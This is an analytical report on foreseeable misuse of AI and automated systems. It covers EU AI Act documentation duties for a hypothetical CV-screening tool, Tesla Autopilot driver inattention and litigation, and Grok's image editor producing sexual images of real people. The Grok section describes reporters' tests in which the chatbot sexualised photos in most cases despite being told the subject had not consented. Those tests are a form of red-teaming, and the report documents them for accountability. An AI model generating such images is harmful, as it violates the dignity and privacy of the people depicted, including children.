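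The Act deliberately limits providers' duties in two other ways. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Under the recital, providers should not have to give the system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, although they are encouraged to consider it. The CV firm, for example, could leave its model as it is and use a simple filter to block keywords that some applicants hide in their CVs in white text.

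### Trade-offs in the technical file

The provider has to explain its design in its technical documentation. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists what that documentation must contain. One item requires the main design choices, the reasons for them, what the system is "designed to optimise for", and "the decisions about any possible trade-off" in the technical methods the provider chose to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

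Those requirements include accuracy and human oversight. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of both. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number, and the provider must declare the level in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build oversight into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

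Speed isn't among the Act's requirements. A provider that weakens oversight to make its product faster has to record the decision, because it affects oversight. But Annex IV has no obvious place to record a decision to cut testing from six months to six weeks to beat a rival to market, as long as the provider believes the shorter testing was good enough. Similarly, the Act protects privacy as a fundamental right and regulates the quality of training data, but detailed rules on personal data are in the EU's data protection law.

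The Act directly addresses one conflict between privacy and fairness. To check whether a CV tool treats ethnic groups differently, a provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally bars it from processing. The Act allows the provider to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. The provider must record why its use of the data meets these conditions. The July 2026 amendments extended this permission to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk.

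Regulators, but not the public, can read the technical file. Employers get the instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy, its oversight measures and any foreseeable misuse that could cause harm. The instructions don't have to mention the options the provider decided against. A rejected job applicant has no right under Annex IV to see either document.

### A CV-screening tool with a fast and a slow option

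A hypothetical software firm is about to sell a tool that scores job applicants by their work history and sorts their applications into a shortlist and a reject pile. Some recruitment tools can avoid high-risk status, for example if they do only a narrow procedural task, but tools that profile people never can. Scoring applicants by their work history is profiling, so this tool is high-risk.

The firm tests two versions on 10,000 past applications, 2,000 of them from people a panel of experienced recruiters considered qualified. The automatic version rejects people without anyone reading their CVs. In the reviewed version, recruiters spend four minutes on each of the 3,000 rejections closest to the borderline and can overrule the tool. Before testing, the firm decided that the product must reject no more than 8% of qualified applicants. It also decided that this rate must differ by no more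 than 6 percentage points between people with and without a career break, since many people who take such breaks are mothers.

| | Automatic | Reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to finish | 1 hour | 5 working days |
| Recruiters' time | None | 200 hours |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | 120 of 2,000 (6%) |
| – with a career break | 96 of 400 (24%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
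| – without a career break | 144 of 1,600 (9%) | 80 of 1,600 (5%) |
| Unqualified applicants wrongly shortlisted | 400 of 8,000 (5%) | 460 of 8,000 (5.8%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Personal data | CVs without names or photos, deleted after 30 days | The same CVs, plus recruiters' notes on 3,000 people, kept for six months |

The two versions have almost the same overall accuracy. A firm that reported only that figure could truthfully say that review adds 200 hours of work and improves accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. But review also halves the number of qualified people who lose their chance, and reduces the gap for people with career breaks from 15 points to 5. Annex IV would help a regulator here because it requires the provider to explain why its performance measures suit the system, and to give its accuracy for particular groups where relevant.

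The firm also tests what happens when recruiters rush. At 30 seconds per CV they finish in 25 hours, but rescue only 30 of the wrongly rejected applicants instead of 120. The error rate is then 10.5%, not much better than with no review at all. The trade-off entry in the firm's technical file might read:

> This decision concerns whether the tool may reject applicants when no recruiter has read a borderline CV, which affects human oversight (Article 14) and accuracy (Article 15). We compared automatic rejection with a version in which recruiters review the 3,000 rejections closest to the borderline in every 10,000 applications. Before testing, we set limits of 8% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected and a 6-point gap for career breaks. The automatic version reached 12% and 15 points, and the reviewed version 6% and 5 points; signed test reports are attached. We will sell only the reviewed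 version, and employers cannot switch review off. Review takes 200 hours of recruiters' time, adds a five-day delay, puts 60 more unqualified people on the shortlist, and means keeping notes on 3,000 applicants for six months. We expect 120 qualified people to be wrongly rejected even with review, or about 210 if recruiters rush. To limit rushing, the tool pauses anyone who averages less than two minutes per CV, and the instructions state how many hours employers should budget. The head of product has accepted this decision by name, and we will review it after 50,000 applications or one year, whichever comes first.

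An entry like this would probably satisfy the Act, though no regulator has yet had to assess one. It also goes beyond the wording of Annex IV, which requires a record of "decisions" about trade-offs but doesn't mention rejected options, their drawbacks or the person responsible. A less careful firm could write "We chose human review over automatic rejection to improve oversight" and argue that this is enough. The strongest argument against that reading is Recital 65, under which a provider choosing its safeguards should "document and explain the choices made".

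### The ICO's method for privacy and accuracy

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has a more detailed method, though for a narrower kind of conflict. Its guidance concerns personal data, so it is mainly for the organisation that decides how to use the data, here normally the employer. An employer in Manchester that bought the CV tool would therefore write its own analysis in a data protection impact assessment, whatever the provider had put in its technical file.

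Suppose the provider offers the employer an add-on that looks at applicants' postcodes and public social media posts. Before any review, this lowers the tool's rate of wrong rejections from 12% to 9%. The ICO's method has five steps, and the employer might apply them like this:

1. List the trade-offs. The add-on would spare 60 qualified people a wrong rejection, but would collect personal posts from all 10,000 applicants.
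2. Look for options that avoid the conflict. The employer asks the provider to test a text box where applicants can explain a career break. That lowers the rate to 10%, which is two-thirds of the improvement without a single social media post.
3. Decide, using criteria set in advance and with approval from someone outside the project. The employer chooses the text box.
4. Record the method, the reasons and the rejected add-on.
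5. Review the decision when the applicants or the available techniques change.

The second step, which has no equivalent in Annex IV, is the most valuable because a developer can document a well-argued choice between two bad options without revealing that nobody looked for a third.

The ICO also suggests comparing human and algorithmic accuracy. If recruiters working alone took 667 hours over the 10,000 CVs and wrongly rejected 9% of the qualified applicants, the reviewed version would be faster and more accurate than them, while the automatic version would only be faster. The ICO holds senior managers accountable for such decisions, along with data scientists, but it calls a "zero tolerance" approach to risk unrealistic.

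The latest update listed on the guidance's accountability chapter is from 15 March 2023. According to a notice above it, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed UK data protection law, and all the relevant provisions are in force. The notice doesn't mention a replacement for the chapter, so the method still seems to be the ICO's published advice, but an employer should check the legal details against the new Act.

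### Does foreseeable misuse include deliberate abuse?

Suppose an employer uses graduation dates to estimate applicants' ages and deliberately adjusts the CV tool to reject anyone over 50. In the product safety tradition, manufacturers could mostly ignore people acting in bad faith. Whether the provider had a duty to anticipate the employer's conduct depends on how far the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse extends beyond that tradition.

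There is a reasonable case that the Act's concept of foreseeable misuse is narrow. Recital 65 describes it in almost the same words as ISO/IEC's product-safety guide. Article 15 also separately requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system behaves, which would be partly redundant if foreseeable misuse already covered every kind of attack.

The case for counting deliberate misuse as "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is stronger. The Act's definition doesn't require good faith, and Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) treats malicious manipulation of an AI system in critical infrastructure as something its provider should foresee. The best evidence comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that generate sexual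 images of real people without consent. The ban includes general systems that predictably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Under a recital on how to judge those safeguards, a provider must take account of foreseeable misuse, "including reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures", and people circumvent safeguards deliberately. The recital is about the ban and doesn't formally govern the rules for high-risk systems, but the Act has a single definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for both.

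The limit probably depends much more on how predictable the abuse is than on the abuser's motive. The ban covers results that people can get without "significant technical modification" of the system, which suggests where the limit might be. An employer can discriminate by age without modifying the system, by setting a filter on graduation dates, and the CV firm should expect this. If the employer instead hired engineers to rebuild the model, the firm would have a much better excuse.

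### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

The phrase "judged to be acceptable" does not specify who judges, but in practice the provider does. Of the systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can currently require assessment by an outside body before sale. The provider of a CV-screening tool assesses its own compliance, and a regulator may or may not review the file later.

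The standard the provider should apply is also in dispute. The Commission's original proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable, particularly if read narrowly, and preferred the European Parliament's draft, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis. Part of their evidence came from medical devices, where, according to a summary of their research published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Commission had insisted that manufacturers reduce risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". Manufacturers' responses suggested that this encouraged companies to hide their cost-benefit analysis rather than stop doing it. If so, the stricter rule made their records less honest, which is a serious problem for a law that relies on documentation.

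The final text of Article 9 doesn't include "as far as possible" or mention costs and benefits. Teichmann reads the article as a version of a safety engineering rule that requires a company to reduce a risk until reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. He accepts that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or intrusions on privacy, and expects regulators and standards bodies to develop them over time.

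The choice of standard can change what the CV firm has to do. If recruiters cost €30 an hour, reviewing the borderline cases costs €6,000 and spares 120 qualified applicants a wrong rejection, at €50 each. Reviewing the other 4,840 rejections as well would cost about €9,700 more. Only 60 of those applicants are qualified, and recruiters would find perhaps 40 of them, at about €240 each. Suppose the firm values sparing someone a wrong rejection at €100.

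| Standard | Review borderline cases? | Review all rejections? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits exceed costs | Yes | No |
| Stop when costs are grossly disproportionate | Yes | Yes, if "grossly" means more than three times the benefit |
| As far as possible | Yes | Yes |

The firm chose the €100 figure itself, and the rejected applicants would probably choose a much higher one. At €250, all three standards lead to the same result. A regulator who wants to challenge the firm's judgement of what is acceptable would do better to question the €100 figure than to argue about the word "grossly", but can question it only if the firm has written it down.

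### Application dates and late standards

The July 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) includes the new dates. The most relevant are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions, including foreseeable misuse, and the first bans |
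| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with a listed purpose, such as recruitment |
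| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Older high-risk systems get an exemption. If a provider sells even one copy of its CV tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that tool without a technical file until it significantly changes the design. Tools for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. Many providers will lose it much sooner because AI products change so often, but it still gives them a reason to release before the deadline and to describe later changes as minor.

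The high-risk duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. These harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into specific procedures, and regulators presume that a provider who follows them complies with the law. The Commission had proposed starting the duties only once the standards and other guidance were available, with a final deadline in case they never were, but legislators chose fixed dates. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that the duties will therefore apply whether or not the standards are finished. If they aren't, each provider would have to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is.

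Even finished standards might not help much with trade-offs. A standard can specify how the CV firm should measure wrong rejections and who should sign the test report. It is much less likely to specify how many wrong rejections are acceptable to save recruiters a week of work, because the answer would be different for a tool that sorts emergency calls.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do so many things that it barely has an intended purpose. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse applies to AI systems, which are finished products, and not to the models inside them. For the most capable models, the Act instead uses the term systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced abilities and has a large effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects"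 on health, safety, security, rights or society. Developers of these models therefore have to consider foreseeable harm without first deciding whether it came from proper use or misuse.

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission says this includes considering how the model behaves as an agent, acting by itself and using other software. A model's autonomy and access to tools can also determine whether it counts as having systemic risk.

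The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. The four responsibilities that DG CNECT describes come from its Safety and Security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk. Developers who sign the chapter write a safety framework that sets out how they will judge risks, and a report on each model for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The European Parliament and Council describe the code's legal effect as limited because following it, unlike following a harmonised standard, doesn't create a presumption that the developer complies with the Act. But developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance if the regulators have assessed it as adequate.

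If the CV firm builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model, it is still the provider of the high-risk system and has to write the technical file. The firm may not know why the model marks down career breaks, or what the model's developer gave up to make it faster. The Act generally requires the developer to give such firms information about the model's abilities and limits, but the firm would still have to run its own tests to produce figures like those in the table.

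### Product liability and missing evidence

Regulators enforce the AI Act's record-keeping duty. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers defective products put on the market after 9 December 2026, gives injured people a way to use those records in court.

Article 7 of the directive requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. A recital extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration while operating a machine. This seems narrower than the AI Act's definition, and deliberate abuse would rarely qualify. The directive also covers only certain harms, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A qualified applicant who missed out on a job because of the CV tool couldn't claim under the directive, because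 it doesn't cover discrimination alone or lost earnings without an injury.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to read a child's X-ray, although its maker tested it only on adults, and the tool misses a fracture. If the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, which could include the technical file and any entry about whether to block children's scans. The court presumes that the product was defective if the maker refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The maker can try to disprove the presumption in either case.

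This weakens the legal argument for writing less down. If a maker's file shows that it foresaw the use on children and did nothing, that file is the family's best evidence. But a maker that kept no file has little evidence to defend its design. It might avoid the presumption for withholding evidence, since it can't disclose a document that never existed. Once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices in August 2028, though, not having the file will itself break the law, and the family could argue that this breach is enough for the court to presume a defect.

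## Tesla Autopilot and drivers who stop watching the road

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Together they can steer, accelerate and brake for many miles at a time. But Autopilot is only a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation, which means the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when the system fails. Drivers who look away rarely mean any harm, so this misuse is careless and stems from over-reliance. Most of the public record comes from a federal court in Florida and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

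### Why attention fades

The better a driver-assistance system works, the less reason a driver has to watch it. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 5,000 miles, and its owner drives 50 miles each working day. She will go about five months between mistakes, and on every uneventful day she learns that she can safely look away. If engineers reduce the rate to one mistake every 50,000 miles, she will go about four years between mistakes.

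The improved system is ten times safer if the driver stays equally alert. But suppose she misses 1 in 100 of the original system's mistakes and 1 in 5 of the improved system's. The original then crashes once every 500,000 miles and the improved one once every 250,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a better system can be more dangerous if the driver's attention falls far enough. Programmers who approve an AI agent's actions one after another face a similar problem.

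According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), acknowledged that drivers can become complacent when a highly automated system seems reliable. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them.

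The order comes from a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2019. The driver, George McGee, testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely with Autopilot on and knew the car would not stop at stop signs, but that he thought it would stop for a parked car. A warning that the driver is responsible, which McGee already accepted, would do little to correct that belief.

### What Tesla chose

In 2019 Tesla checked drivers' attention by sensing the small turning force of a hand resting on the steering wheel. This is a poor measure of attention because it can flag a driver who is watching the road with a light grip and miss one who keeps a hand on the wheel while looking at his phone. In older cars, drivers could fool the sensor by jamming an orange into the wheel, according to InsideEVs. In 2021 Tesla began using the cabin camera, in cars that had one, to check for inattention.

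Drivers who ignored the warnings got a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive, as NHTSA explained when it closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned his car. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot. When he crashed on his last trip, he had received one strikeout and five audible warnings and was one chime away from another strikeout. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

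The owner's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. But the software also allowed it on two-lane county roads, where it normally capped the speed at 45 mph. After investigating a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had advised six carmakers, including Tesla, to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla didn't respond. It argues that NHTSA later rejected the NTSB's advice, and that the driver decides where to use a Level 2 system.

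Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that the system resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering and then switched Autosteer off. The rival systems in NHTSA's tests paused for the driver and then resumed by themselves.

NHTSA also criticised the name Autopilot, which "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". Other carmakers mostly used words like "assist". The evidence that the name misled people is weaker. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 7% of drivers (47 of 675) thought the car could drive itself. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the people suing Tesla, conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name confused users.

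Each choice had a stricter alternative. The costs in this table are estimates, since Tesla doesn't seem to have published its own.

| | Tesla in 2019 | Stricter option | Cost to drivers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention check | Force on the wheel | Camera that follows the driver's eyes | Less privacy, and false alarms if sunglasses confuse it |
| Lockout | Until the driver shifts into Park and back | Several days | Long trips without help, sometimes because of false alarms |
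| Roads | Highways and some ordinary roads | Only the roads in the manual | Steering by hand for the rest of the trip |
| Manual steering | Switches Autosteer off | Pauses Autosteer briefly | Probably none |
| Name | Autopilot | A name with "assist" in it | None, though Tesla loses a selling point |

McGee bought the car partly for his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, and he crashed a few miles from home on a road unsuitable for Autopilot. Limiting Autopilot to suitable roads would have prevented him from using it on that stretch. The last two options would hardly have inconvenienced drivers, so convenience is a poor reason for rejecting them.

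According to NHTSA's first investigation, Tesla knew its customers were likely to misuse Autopilot and had tested the ways they might do so (Hawkins, 2017, *Tesla knew drivers were going to turn on Autopilot*). The investigation found no defect trend.

### What the regulator found

NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It closed the case in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes reported up to August 2023.

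| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer, apparently without realising | 111 | 0 |
| NHTSA set the crash aside | 489 | 16 |

NHTSA excluded crashes when, for example, it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. A headline figure of 956 Autopilot crashes would therefore be about twice the number NHTSA used for its conclusions.

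For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19 of those. At 65 mph, a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators checked how drivers reacted, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

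NHTSA's crash data is good evidence that the drivers weren't paying attention, but weaker evidence that Autopilot was the reason. The agency studied crashes, so drivers who caught Autopilot's mistakes in time are missing from the data. Distracted drivers in ordinary cars also brake late. To show that Autopilot makes people look away more often, researchers would need to compare similar drivers on similar roads with and without it.

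Drivers had crashed while satisfying Tesla's attention check, so the check was failing to detect inattention. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks with a permissive system. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

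### The recall and whether it worked

In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall 2,031,220 cars. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. It also wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. The entry for the cause of the defect is "NR", for "not reported". The report explains what Tesla changed, but not why it chose the original design or what alternatives it considered.

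The remedy was a software update that, depending on the car's hardware, made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks for drivers using it away from controlled-access highways or approaching traffic lights and stop signs. It would also eventually suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Cummings thought the suspension feature would probably have prevented McGee's crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended that day. Tesla still did not limit Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

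NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on the day it closed the main investigation. By then it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Making it optional spares attentive drivers some reminders, but the drivers who most need the stricter setting are probably the least likely to choose it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

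The 20 crashes don't show whether the remedy reduced risk, because that depends on how far the updated cars had driven and how often they would have crashed without the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update by the end of 2025, but this measures only delivery. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion, so the inquiry is probably still open.

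### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, overriding the 45 mph cap. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

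McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or apply the emergency brakes. About 66 seconds before the crash, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. Autopilot displayed another visual alert and shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact.

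Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it could be used on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers poorly and did not brake for obstacles outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone, for a total of $243 million.

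Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which tracks the case, still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling seems to have come since.

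The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Tesla (2025) argued in its request to Bloom that Florida law allows them only for recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and that a Florida appeals court had rejected them earlier that year on nearly identical evidence in *Tesla v. Banner*. But before the trial, Bloom thought jurors could fairly conclude that the company had shown "reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit, according to WYSU (2025), a public radio station.

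Tesla also argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the company's share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) supports removing the entire punitive award, partly because the jury found McGee mainly responsible.

### Tesla's defence

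Tesla blames the crash entirely on McGee, who was speeding in the dark and pressing the accelerator while he looked for his phone. The company had warned him in the manual and with a message every time he switched on Autosteer, and he accepted that driving was his responsibility. Tesla also says that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that almost any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many more people. It argues that companies will stop adding such features if juries punish carmakers for what those few drivers do.

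The argument about McGee's foot has some force, because the family's own experts accepted that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped him from accelerating. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that in another fatal crash, in which a Tesla hit a home in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

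The argument that no other car could have stopped is weaker, because it addresses only the complaint about braking. With a better attention check, McGee might have lost access to Autopilot weeks earlier. Tesla says the experts never identified a comparable 2019 car with all the features they wanted, but General Motors had been selling a system with some of them since 2017. That system, Super Cruise, used a camera to monitor the driver and worked only on mapped highways.

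Tesla's public statements also undermined its warnings. In a company video, Tesla had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. But there is no evidence that McGee saw the video or heard any of Musk's statements, and he said that Musk had not influenced his decision to buy the car.

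### Does Autopilot reduce crashes?

Tesla publishes crash rates that appear to show its cars are far safer with Autopilot on than off. But people tend to use Autopilot on highways, which have no cross traffic and few pedestrians, so a fair comparison has to account for the type of road. If Autopilot did make the cars far safer, any restriction on it could lead to more deaths as well as inconvenience drivers.

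Suppose that Autopilot has no effect on safety at all. The figures below are invented.

| | Autopilot on | Autopilot off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of miles on highways | 95% | 30% |
| Crashes per million highway miles | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Crashes per million miles on other roads | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes per million miles overall | 0.29 | 0.78 |

Autopilot would look 2.7 times as safe as driving without it even if it had no effect on crash risk, and 1.8 times as safe even if it made crashes 50% more likely on every kind of road.

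Differences between drivers can mislead in the same way. Cautious owners may use Autopilot more or less than reckless ones. An owner may also switch it off in heavy rain, so the most dangerous miles count as human driving. Comparing Teslas with the average American car adds problems, because Teslas are newer on average and their owners probably differ from other drivers in age and income.

NHTSA also found gaps in the crash counts. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and it may not hear about a crash if the car has no signal or the impact breaks the antenna. Only 18% of the crashes that US police record involve airbags, so comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-recorded crashes would make Teslas look more than five times as safe as other cars even if they were no safer. The missing crashes matter less when comparing Teslas with Autopilot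 on and off, as long as Tesla misses the same share of crashes in both groups.

None of this shows that Autopilot is dangerous. It may well prevent some crashes, but researchers can't tell from Tesla's overall crash rates whether it does. They would need crash and mileage data separated by road, weather and driver.

### Settlements and investigations in 2026

Tesla has settled other cases since the Florida verdict, including, in June 2026, a lawsuit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2023, as Chen (2026) reported in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*. Full Self-Driving is more capable than Autopilot and also handles city streets, but a driver must still supervise it.

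In September, Tesla settled a case over a Model S that hit a fire truck in California in 2023, killing the driver, Genesis Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injuring his brother. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) that the judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim to go ahead. The terms are confidential. Because the case settled before trial, the public may never see the internal documents that would have explained Tesla's design decisions.

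A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek. The same month, NHTSA (2026) upgraded an investigation into whether Tesla's software can detect when its cameras' view is impaired, and whether it warns the driver. Electrek reports that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles. Even a driver who has learned to trust the system might look up in time if the car warned him early enough.

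## Grok's image editor and sexual images of real people

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded. X, Musk's social network, has let users generate text and images with Grok since 2024. In late December 2025, people began using Grok's image editor on X to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual pictures. Much of this misuse was deliberate, unlike the inattention of Tesla's drivers, so a warning would have stopped few of these users.

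### From launch to the January limits

Grok's image editor changed photographs according to typed instructions. It worked on pictures that other people had posted, and X didn't ask those people for permission. Grok's account then published the results publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes pictures of children undressed, in sexual positions and sometimes suffering physical harm.

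X first responded at the start of January by warning users through its safety account that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, who are easier to trace because X has their payment details. The UK prime minister's office objected that X had turned making unlawful images into a "premium service". People could still use Grok's separate app without paying.

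On 14 January, X announced broader limits. It said xAI had restricted image editing, and had blocked images of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", but it didn't name the countries (Jones, 2026, *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot*).

The new limits did not work reliably. Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok to sexualise the images, telling it that the person shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The reporters chose the requests, so these aren't the rates for ordinary users. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated the finding in October, but tests from January are weak evidence of how Grok behaves now.

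### How many images Grok made

The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly, a trade publication, reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Briefly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* gives a figure of 2% for people who looked 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and the category includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. "Minimal attire" would also include a picture of a man in swimming trunks that he requested himself. The study covers one holiday week and gives proportions but no total.

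Campaigners and researchers more often quote totals. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wrote that Grok had produced over 3 million non-consensual sexual images of women and minors in 11 days. Vergnolle writes that users made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Both figures match an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, which examined a random sample of 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and scaled up the results.

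About 100 images in CCDH's sample were sexualised images of children. The estimated total of 23,000 is not a minimum, because with a count that small, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age would widen that range. Some of the images may also fall short of the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

The 3 million figure needs more caution. CCDH counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised and didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many images started as a photograph of a real person or how many of those people had agreed. EDRi's term "non-consensual" therefore goes further than the evidence. The number of victims could still be very large. If only one in ten of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented, Grok made 300,000 such images in 11 days.

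### What xAI and X could have foreseen

In June 2019 the developer of DeepNude, an app that produced fake nudes from photographs of clothed women, withdrew it within days after it became widely known, saying "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". Other developers still released similar apps, so by December 2025 anyone building an image editor had more than six years of examples to learn from.

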